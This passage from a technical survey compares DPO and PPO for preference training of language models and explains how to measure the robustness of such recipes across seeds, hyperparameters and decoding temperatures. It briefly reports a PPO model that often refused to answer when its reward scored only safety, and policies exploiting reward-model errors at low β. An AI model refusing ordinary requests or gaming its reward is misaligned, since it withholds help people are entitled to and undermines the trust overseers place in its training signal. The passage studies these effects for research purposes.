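If the policy gives replies 1 and 2 probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. This loss reaches its minimum whenever $b=0$, even if the policy gives most of the probability to reply 3. PPO can't produce a policy that gives reply 3 any probability, because the reference model never writes that reply and the KL penalty would be infinite.

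Real language models never give a reply a probability of exactly zero, so PPO's protection is only partial. Suppose the reference model gives reply 3 a probability of 1% and the other two 49.5% each, with β = 0.1. If the reward model scores replies 1 and 3 equally, and reply 2 far lower, the optimal policy writes reply 3 about 2% of the time. If the reward model overrates reply 3 by half a point, that share rises to 75%. PPO is safer only when the reward model's errors are small relative to β.

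Xu and colleagues also tested the argument with small networks that chose among eight replies to each of eight prompts. DPO raised the probability of one reply outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated such replies too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. Razin and colleagues observed a similar problem, called likelihood displacement, in real language models. Probability moves to text that neither reply in a preference pair contains.

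### How much the starting model and data matter

To see whether this affects full-sized models, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the SafeRLHF comparisons. They first fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a general instruction data set whose replies differ from those in SafeRLHF. They then tried further fine-tuning on safe SafeRLHF replies and removed some of the preference pairs. The table gives the share of safe replies and a helpfulness score relative to a model released with the data set:

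| Change | DPO, safe | DPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe | PPO, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | 55.4% | −4.19 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Further fine-tuning on safe replies | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| Pairs with two unsafe replies removed | 80.8% | 2.46 | 92.6% | 5.88 |
| Pairs with two safe replies removed too | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

DPO's safety rate varied by 40 points and PPO's by 7, which supports the claim that DPO depends more on a match between model and data. Helpfulness varied more for PPO, by about 14 points compared with about 7 for DPO. After the last change, the reward model scored only safety, and the PPO model often refused to answer.

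The starting model mattered even more for code. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO averaged 12.8% when training started from a version fine-tuned on the task, and 0.24% when it started from the pretrained model. With PPO, the average fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%.

Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, using a reward model to label each round's new replies. After four rounds, 99.9% of the replies were safe, about the same as for PPO, but helpfulness was still low, at −2.96.

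### Three changes to PPO

PPO needed repairs as well. Xu and colleagues started with a batch size of 64 and added advantage normalisation, a larger batch, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. This last change replaces the fixed reference model with an exponential moving average:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\mu\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\mu)\,\theta$$

With μ = 0.99, for example, the reference model's weights move 1% of the way towards the policy's at each update. The KL penalty then limits the policy's rate of change more than its final distance from the SFT model. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference model holds the policy back on difficult tasks.

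The table shows the effect of adding one change at a time. A separate reward model scored the dialogue. The APPS columns give the share of problems that at least one of five programs solves, and the CodeContests column uses 1,000 programs instead of five.

| Version | Dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
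| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| Advantage normalisation added | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Larger batch added | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| Moving-average reference added | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On dialogue, the first version already achieved nearly all of the improvement. On APPS, the same version solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model, and the three changes together more than doubled its score. So how much tuning PPO needs depends heavily on the task. The dialogue model had 7 billion parameters and the code model had 34 billion, so model size may contribute to the difference.

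### Results on dialogue and code

With all three changes, PPO did somewhat better than DPO on dialogue. GPT-4 compared their replies to 100 prompts and rated PPO's better 42 times and DPO's better 30 times, with 28 ties. The difference of 12 has a standard error of about 8, so it could be due to chance. Human judges also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%. The separate reward model scored PPO at 0.718, iterative DPO at 0.678 and ordinary DPO at 0.611.

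The results differed far more on code. On CodeContests, a set of harder programming problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. But on introductory APPS problems, the 7-billion-parameter PPO model scored 29.4%, slightly below the SFT model's 30.0%.

A score of zero suggests that DPO training had broken the model, and Xu and colleagues report that it wrote many meaningless snippets. This DPO recipe failed, but the result is a poor estimate of what DPO can do because the tuning was unequal. For the main results, they fixed DPO's learning rate at $10^{-6}$ and β at 0.1 and varied only the batch size. For PPO, they made the three changes above. On code, they also trained PPO for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. They stopped DPO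 after one epoch because its performance had deteriorated. A lower learning rate would have been an obvious remedy.

An additional test varied β for both methods:

| β | PPO, dialogue | DPO, dialogue | PPO, APPS | DPO, APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | not applicable | 13.0% | not applicable |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.609 | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.611 | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 0.597 | 14.9% | 12.3% |

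On dialogue, PPO was more sensitive to β than DPO, but its worst score was higher than DPO's best. Between β = 0.05 and β = 0.2, PPO's score varied by 0.091 and DPO's by 0.014. The same β doesn't have the same effect in both methods, and the test didn't vary the learning rates or include the β values of 0.01 and below that gave Gorbatovski and colleagues their best DPO chat models.

### A smaller lead across five data sets

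PPO's advantage shrank when both methods got a modest hyperparameter search. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started from Tülu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. It trained the model with each method on the same preference data and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks, including mathematics, coding, safety and instruction following. Before this training, the model averaged 56.8.

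| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO did better on every data set, by 0.7 points on average. Moving from the worst of these data sets to the best raised the score by 6.3 points with either method, nine times PPO's average advantage. Ivison and colleagues tried DPO on 14 data sets in all, and its scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A team with poor preference data therefore has much more to gain from replacing the data than from switching algorithms.

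The average also hides differences between skills. PPO led by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, and DPO led by 2.5 on truthfulness. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data set, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four data sets, their safety scores differed by less than a point.

For DPO, Ivison and colleagues tried learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ and β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in pilot experiments. They chose the middle value of each. For PPO, they tried four KL coefficients from 0.01 to 0.05, several batch arrangements and up to three epochs. Training for more than one epoch didn't help and occasionally made PPO collapse.

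The pilots used HH and UltraFeedback, and the settings chosen there were used on all five data sets. PPO led by an average of 0.65 points on the two pilot data sets and 0.7 on the other three, so applying the settings to new data seems to have hurt neither method much more than the other. However, the DPO search changed the learning rate by a factor of ten, which is coarse given that Mahadik and colleagues found that twofold changes could make a large difference.

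The lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant by the test Ivison and colleagues used, but it is small compared with other variation in their results. They report a score of 62.2 for PPO on UltraFeedback in one comparison and 61.7 for the same setup in another.

Better reward models made PPO easier to tune. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β fell. With a 70-billion-parameter one, PPO tolerated lower values of β, and its best score rose from 62.2 to 62.8. We would expect this if a low β does harm mainly by letting the policy exploit the reward model's errors.

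PPO produced both the best and the worst results when Ivison and colleagues reused their earlier hyperparameters on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The SFT model scored 61.3 and DPO scored 64.1. Two PPO runs scored 64.9 and 65.8, but a third, with more mathematics and coding prompts, scored 58.9, below the SFT model.

### What does PPO's lead cost?

With the 13-billion-parameter model, PPO took about three days on UltraFeedback, after about ten hours of training for the reward model. DPO took nine hours. If the hardware was the same, a team could do nine DPO runs in the time needed for one PPO run and its reward model, which is enough to try every combination of three learning rates and three β values. The reward model is reusable, so each further PPO run would take as long as eight DPO runs.

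Comparing best scores leaves out this difference. PPO scored 1.2 points higher than DPO on UltraFeedback, and whether nine DPO runs would close that gap depends on how good the first configuration was. If a team already has settings that suit its model and data, more runs may add little. On a new model, searching for good settings could matter much more than the choice of algorithm. Mahadik and colleagues found that their worst DPO configurations did worse than the SFT model.

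PPO can be faster, but at the expense of its lead. Generating replies took more than 95% of its training time, so Ivison and colleagues tried generating more of them at once while still updating the policy on 64 at a time:

| Prompts per batch | Replies per prompt | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
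| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

The fastest version took a fifth of the time but scored only 0.1 points higher than DPO. With 512 prompts, the policy has taken seven gradient steps before training on the last group of 64 replies, so those replies come from an outdated policy. The first attempt was severely unstable because the program also used outdated value estimates. Recomputing the value estimates and log-probabilities for each group of 64 fixed the instability.

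### Learning from an outdated policy

In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues measured how much outdated samples harm each method. They wanted to save time by generating replies while the policy trains, as Mistral later did with Magistral.

The experiments used Pythia models trained on Reddit summarisation. A larger reward model replaced human annotators, both to label the preference data and to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Each round of training generated $N$ minibatches of 512 summaries from one version of the policy, then updated the policy on them one by one, so a larger $N$ meant more outdated samples. At $N=1$, every update used current samples, while at $N=64$ the last update used samples from 63 steps earlier.

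PPO had the best results at $N=1$ and did almost as well at $N=2$, but its win rate fell steadily as $N$ rose further. When Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against distance from the SFT model, PPO's results for every $N$ lay on roughly the same curve. Outdated samples mainly slowed PPO's progress along the curve, so a longer run might recover some of the lost win rate.

Online DPO tolerated outdated samples much better than PPO. It samples two replies from the policy, ranks them with a reward model and applies the DPO loss to the pair. At $N=4$, it reached a higher win rate than PPO at a lower KL divergence, and at $N=64$, it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. RLOO lost performance much as PPO did.

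The number of samples can't explain this advantage. Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested a method that drew two replies and did supervised training on the better one, and its performance fell too. They suspect that the DPO loss is robust because it contrasts a better reply with a worse one. Larger policies made online DPO even more robust, but larger reward models didn't.

This result doesn't apply to ordinary DPO, which never uses fresh samples. Online DPO needs a reward model and a rollout temperature, so it loses much of DPO's simplicity. But the result shows that some of PPO's sensitivity comes from its loss rather than from sampling during training. With an 8-billion-parameter chat model, asynchronous training matched the quality of ordinary training and either took about 40% less time or ran about 40% faster, depending on how the speed-up is calculated.

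Later work suggests that methods related to PPO can also handle old samples if they correct for them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace the instability of REINFORCE and GRPO on old samples to the importance weights, the same kind of probability ratio that PPO clips. A few samples can get such large weights that they dominate the update. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

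$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 512 samples have equal weights, the effective sample size is 512. If one weight is 100 and the others are 1, it drops to about 36. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and uses a baseline designed for outdated samples. Training stayed stable with samples up to 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method designed for old samples equalled or beat GRPO on mathematics and code.

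### Open recipes use both

Developers can use DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 recipe for Llama 3.1 starts with SFT, continues with DPO on preference pairs and ends with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The institute trained its OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models in the same order.

*Olmo 3* (2025) tests whether the DPO stage is still worthwhile. Its developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, once after SFT alone and once after SFT and DPO. The run that started from the DPO model did better overall, and the other run didn't overtake it on any evaluation, though the two ended close together on some benchmarks, such as the competition problems of AIME 2025. DPO also improved the SFT model, whereas further supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred replies from the same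 pairs lowered its scores on every task.

Developers have moved away from PPO for the reinforcement-learning stage. The developers of OLMo 2 switched to GRPO for their 32-billion-parameter model. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the popularity of GRPO and RLOO to value networks being resource-intensive and unstable. But a GRPO update has to wait for the slowest reply in each group.

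These recipes still required hyperparameter searches. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that sweeps for both SFT and DPO showed OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Tülu 3 recipe used for Llama 3.1. The developers tuned SFT separately for the 32-billion-parameter model, trying five learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and running a second seed only for the best one, 4 × 10⁻⁶. The reinforcement-learning stage used a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the 13-billion-parameter one.

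Two studies of whether one can detect a model's training data have since retrained models from these families. Their settings show how much the values differ between stages:

| Study and model | SFT learning rate | DPO learning rate | Reinforcement-learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), OLMo 2, 1B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *WildTrace* (2026), Olmo 3, 7B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

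The second of these DPO runs used a β of 5, fifty times the usual default. That would be extremely high for ordinary DPO, but it is plausible for the length-normalised loss. With that loss and a 200-token reply, it would scale the log-ratio as much as a β of 0.025 does in ordinary DPO.

Running the stages in sequence also complicates tuning. Reinforcement learning starts from the DPO model, so the DPO settings with the best immediate score may not lead to the best final model. For instance, a more concentrated policy could score well after DPO but produce too little variety for GRPO to learn from. To check this, a team would have to run reinforcement learning on several DPO models, so testing each DPO configuration would take much more compute.

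## How can the robustness of an alignment recipe be measured?

A recipe is robust if it still works when someone else uses it with another model or data set, slightly different hyperparameters, another random seed or another decoding temperature. The best score from one search can't show this. Measuring robustness takes a set of training runs fixed in advance, because adjusting a search halfway through can make almost any recipe look robust.

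### Fixing the search before the first run

The plan specifies which settings will vary, their ranges, and how much computing each recipe may use. For example, a tester could draw 12 configurations at random for each recipe and train each one once, then retrain the three best and the published default with three new seeds each. Decoding the resulting 24 models at four temperatures on 500 prompts would produce 48,000 replies to judge for each recipe. Evaluation can take a large share of the computing. In the DPO study by Mahadik and colleagues, it used 3,395 of the 11,849 GPU-hours.

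Each hyperparameter's range should be wide enough for results to get worse at both ends. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting performance against each hyperparameter. A curve that stays nearly flat over a wide range indicates an insensitive method. If the curve is still rising at the edge, the range may not include the best value. A few pilot runs at the extremes can help the tester avoid this, but they count towards the budget. If the tester later extends one recipe's range, the other recipes should get the same number of extra runs.

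Proportional changes in learning rate and β matter more than absolute ones, so both should be drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ as between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Twelve random draws have a 93% chance of including at least one from the best fifth of the search space. Adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose the next configuration, can do better than random search. Mahadik and colleagues simulated several adaptive methods on their DPO results and found gains over random search with a budget of about sixteen full runs, but no detectable gain with about two. However, adaptive search concentrates on promising regions, so its runs don't show how a typical configuration performs.

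The plan also needs a rule for choosing the winning configuration, and for DPO that rule shouldn't be validation loss. The prompts used for choosing must be separate from those used for the final score. The plan should also specify how to score runs that crash, rather than leaving them out. A crashed run could get the SFT model's score, since a team would presumably keep that model, or it could get the lowest possible score.

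### Reading the whole distribution

Suppose we test two recipes with five configurations each. Recipe A scores 60, 58, 30, 25 and 20, and recipe B scores 55, 54, 54, 53 and 52. The SFT model scores 40.

| Statistic | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 60 | 55 |
| Median score | 30 | 54 |
| Spread, best minus worst | 40 | 3 |
| Share of runs worse than the SFT model | 60% | 0% |

A comparison of best scores would favour A, although three of its five configurations damaged the model. If the tester excluded those three as failed runs, A would average 59 and seem better than B in every way.

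Which recipe is preferable depends on how many configurations a team can afford to try. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score after $n$ trials:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n]=\sum_v v\,\big[\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\big]$$

Here $\hat P(V\le v)$ is the share of tested configurations that score $v$ or less. Its $n$th power is the chance that all $n$ draws score $v$ or less, so the bracket is the chance that the best of them scores exactly $v$. With three draws from recipe A, for instance, the best score is 60 unless all three miss the configuration that scores 60, so the chance of a best score of 60 is $1-0.8^3$, or 48.8%.

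This formula draws with replacement, meaning that the same configuration can come up twice. The table compares it with drawing without replacement:

| Trials | A, with replacement | B, with replacement | A, without | B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.6 | 53.6 | 38.6 | 53.6 |
| 2 | 47.6 | 54.2 | 49.9 | 54.3 |
| 3 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| 4 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 54.8 |
| 5 | 57.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

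B leads after three trials and A after four when configurations are drawn with replacement, but A already leads after three when they are drawn without it. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the original estimator is biased and tends to be too low, because a search that draws the same configuration twice has tried one fewer distinct configuration. They derived an unbiased alternative.

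A biased estimator can be better than an unbiased one. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators by how often they led to the wrong conclusion about which of two models was better. The two biased estimators did so less often than the unbiased one, which suggests that low variance matters as well. With only five configurations, the crossing point is uncertain whichever estimator is used, so a report should name the estimator and show the whole curve.

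Similar crossings occur in real experiments. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a neural network on a sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the neural network did for larger budgets. In another experiment, they compared three ways of giving a classifier pretrained word representations. The simplest was best for budgets under two hours, the second for roughly six hours to a day, and the third for much longer budgets, such as ten days.

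That second comparison measured the budget in time, which is also fairer for PPO and DPO. If a PPO run takes eight times as long as a DPO run, as in the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, one PPO trial should be compared with eight DPO trials. The formula assumes randomly drawn configurations, so it doesn't apply directly to a grid that somebody extended wherever results looked promising. It also can't predict scores for more trials than the tester ran.

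### Does one configuration work in several settings?

The statistics so far describe one model and one data set, but many teams reuse a configuration that worked elsewhere without doing their own search. The resulting loss is the best score in the new setting minus the borrowed configuration's score there. This loss is worth reporting both in points and as normalised regret.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure something slightly different, namely how much a method gains from separate tuning in each setting. They first put all settings on a common scale:

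$$\Gamma(e,h)=\frac{p(e,h)-p_5(e)}{p_{95}(e)-p_5(e)}$$

Here $p(e,h)$ is the average performance of configuration $h$ in setting $e$, and $p_5$ and $p_{95}$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results in that setting. Percentiles are less noisy than the minimum and maximum, which depend on single results. For $E$ settings, a method's sensitivity is then

$$\Phi=\frac1E\sum_e\max_h\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac1E\sum_e\Gamma(e,h)$$

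The first term is the average score when the tester chooses the best configuration separately for each setting. The second is the average score of the best single configuration for all of them. For example, three configurations might have these normalised scores on two preference data sets:

| Configuration | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
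| Z | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

Tuning separately gives X on the first data set and Y on the second, for an average of 0.95. The best single configuration is Z, with 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.25. The loss from reuse is much larger, at 0.7 for a team that takes X from the first data set to the second. Z would have been safer, but the team could only have learned that by testing on both data sets. The loss from reuse measures the risk of reusing the best configuration from another data set, while Φ measures how good a well-chosen default could be.

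Reports should give sensitivity together with the tuned score, because a method that fails equally with every configuration has a sensitivity of zero. Adkins and colleagues plot the two against each other and use an existing method as the reference point. Suppose a change to PPO raises the tuned score from 0.80 to 0.88 but raises the sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.25. The change helps teams that tune for each setting, but it hurts teams that use one fixed configuration, because the best such configuration now scores 0.63 instead of 0.70.

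Adkins and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in more than 4.3 million training runs of PPO variants on simulated movement tasks. The variants differed in how they normalised observations, value estimates or advantages, which many practitioners expect to make tuning easier. The variants that improved PPO's tuned performance also made it more sensitive to hyperparameters. The tasks did not involve language, so the result may not carry over to RLHF, but the same measure could be used to test whether it does.

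Noise inflates Φ when each configuration has only one run. Suppose nine configurations are equally good on four data sets, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best score on each data set will be about 1.5 points too high, and the best four-set average will be about 0.7 points too high. The method would then seem to gain about 0.7 points from tuning separately on each data set, when it gains nothing. Three seeds per configuration would reduce this error to about 0.4 points.

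### How many seeds are enough?

The training seed affects the order of the data, the initial values of any new weights and, in PPO, the sampled replies. Its effect varies widely between experiments. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ordinary DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), five DPO runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 49.8% on school mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

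With a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* claims that its five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but DPO varies so much that reaching that chance would take about 80 runs of each method. Even the 4.1-point lead of its ORPO runs over its DPO runs wasn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of variants tested.

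*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used three different seeds to train one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more across the seeds than it did with any change to the data or recipe in the study, though all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length. Seed variation in one outcome is therefore a poor guide to seed variation in another, and a tester needs to measure it for each outcome that matters.

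A pooled score can also hide variation between seeds. *CaveBench* (2026) used SimPO and KTO, another offline loss, to train a 9-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers are sequences of one to six events, with two seeds for each loss. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2% overall but differed by two points on four-event questions. The KTO runs differed by 2.5 points overall and by 6.5 on four-event questions.

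The training method may affect how much results vary between seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared five sequences of training stages on three models, with three seeds each, and found that DPO generally reduced this variation. When GRPO followed DPO, the effect depended on the model and the metric.

The tester should also check that changing the seed changes the training run. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, 12 of 20 DPO variants each ended with the same training loss for all five seeds, apparently because the program presented the data in the same order each time. Identical losses can make a recipe look perfectly stable when the test didn't vary its training.

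The best-scoring configuration also needs to be retrained with new seeds, because luck may have raised its score. If nine equally good configurations are each run once, and the standard deviation across seeds is 2.3 points, the best run will beat the true average by about 3.4 points through luck. Averaging only the new runs, without the original one, removes this error.

### Intervals for a handful of runs

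Since few teams can do 80 runs, they have to show how uncertain their results are. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend stratified bootstrap intervals for experiments with 3 to 10 runs per task. For each task, a program draws as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, and then computes the overall score from all the drawn runs. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. "Stratified" means that the program resamples within each task, so every task keeps its share of the total.

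The method can't make up for missing data. With three runs of one task, there are only ten different combinations to draw, all made up of the three observed scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from three runs were too narrow. They also trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that median scores from only a few runs were often misleading. One algorithm that had looked worse than another in published results may have been better.

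To summarise performance, they recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs and so resists outliers. Resisting outliers makes it a poor measure of robustness. Huang and colleagues had two failures in twelve PPO runs. An interquartile mean of those runs would drop the three lowest and three highest, so it would exclude both failures.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the performance profile, which shows, for every possible score, the share of runs that scored higher. In the earlier example, 40% of recipe A's runs and all of recipe B's score above 50, while 20% of A's and none of B's score above 58.

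The failure rate should be reported with its own confidence interval. If all five runs of a recipe succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, because a recipe that fails 45% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all five runs.

### Decoding is part of the test

The same weights can score differently at different temperatures, so a tester has to choose how to decode each model. Suppose two models have these win rates against a fixed set of replies:

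| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 59% | 58% |
| Q | 62% | 55% | 40% |

If the tester picks the best temperature for each model, Q wins by 62% to 60%, but that result leaves out Q's sharp decline at temperature 1. P wins if both models are tested at 0.5, and Q wins if both are tested at 0. Only the full row shows that Q is slightly better for users who decode greedily and much worse for everyone else. The replies that the models are compared against have to stay the same at every temperature, because comparing the methods only with each other contributed to the conflicting temperature curves described earlier.

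Many evaluations of preference training set the temperature separately for each model family. On AlpacaEval 2, *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) uses 0.7 for Mistral and Qwen-2.5 models, 0.9 for Llama-3 and 0.5 for Gemma-2, and calls these values standard practice. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses 0.9 for Llama-3, but 0.7 for the base version of Mistral and 0.5 for the instruction-tuned versions. *Icon²* (2025) decodes Llama-3 at 0.7 with a repetition penalty. Llama-3 results from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark.

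Each of these papers uses the same temperature for all losses tested on a given model, but a shared temperature can still favor some losses. A loss that concentrates probability on a few replies has an advantage at 0.9, where a flatter distribution would produce more errors, and the ranking might be different at 0.5. Both *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* and *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* decode greedily on Arena-Hard, so if a loss does well on one benchmark and badly on the other, the cause may be the temperature instead of the prompts.

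In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how evaluation settings affect the accuracy of nine models on mathematics problems. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy by up to 15%, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8%. Hardware differences between computing clusters also changed accuracy by up to 8%. Repeating an evaluation with a different sampling seed, which changes only the random draws during decoding, gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Two of the three benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions, so one answer changes the score by about three points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs on such small benchmarks.

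Hochlehnert and colleagues also recommend using each model's best temperature. This suits their purpose of finding out how well each model can do, and it avoids penalising a model for a temperature its developers never intended. But it removes the variation that a robustness test is supposed to measure. Picking the temperature on the test questions also inflates scores. If a model is equally good at all 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, and each score averages ten runs with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the best of the 11 scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average. A tester who wants a best-temperature score should choose the temperature on separate questions and report the scores at every temperature beside it.

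### Why an average win rate can miss unsafe replies

If a change to a recipe turns one good reply in a thousand into a dangerous one, the win rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. The win rate's standard error on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 is about 1.8 points, so this drop is too small to detect. Measuring safety therefore requires separate prompts, a separate metric and more than one reply per prompt.

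Measuring robustness requires several replies per prompt because models with the same average failure rate can behave very differently. If 1% of replies to 100 safety prompts are unsafe, the model may fail on one prompt every time or on every prompt 1% of the time. A test with one reply per prompt always finds a failure in the first case but finds none in the second case 37% of the time.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) sampled the same safety prompts repeatedly at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Some models that scored similarly on a conventional test, which used three replies per prompt at temperature 0, had substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. These failures include both incoherent and harmful replies, so a report should count the two separately.

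Broadwater treats each reply as an independent trial with failure probability $p$, so the chance of seeing at least one failure in $N$ replies is $1-(1-p)^N$. If one reply in a thousand is unsafe, it takes about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Broadwater warns that real replies may be correlated, which would make the estimates look more certain than they are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then uses how the highest of these probabilities grow as prompts are added to forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many prompts as were tested.

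### How consistent are refusals?

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured refusals across both temperature and sampling seeds. The study gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five seeds at each. A language model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests that got more than one label across the five seeds:

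| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Consistency generally fell as temperature rose, but average safety didn't. The share of replies that fully complied was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because some replies were too incoherent to be useful. An evaluator looking only at the average would have judged temperature 1 safest, although the models' decisions were generally less predictable there.

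A label can change without the reply being dangerous. Across all temperatures and seeds, 24.9% of requests got more than one label on average. The share fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Copyright-related requests were by far the least consistent, probably because it is less clear whether answering them does harm.

Greedy decoding should give the same reply every time, so the changes at temperature 0 need another explanation, probably small numerical differences on the graphics processors. Llama gave five identical replies to 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The judge also added noise, giving different labels to identical replies for 9 of the 154 requests where all five of Qwen 2.5's replies matched. Running the judge at temperature 0 should reduce this noise, and judging some identical replies twice shows how much remains.

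Larsen also estimated how many replies a test needs. For Llama, a single reply matched the majority label of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Using three replies raised agreement at temperature 1 to 94.8%. These figures apply to tests of a model's usual behavior. A majority label misses rare failures, since a request that the model refuses 19 times out of 20 is labeled a refusal.

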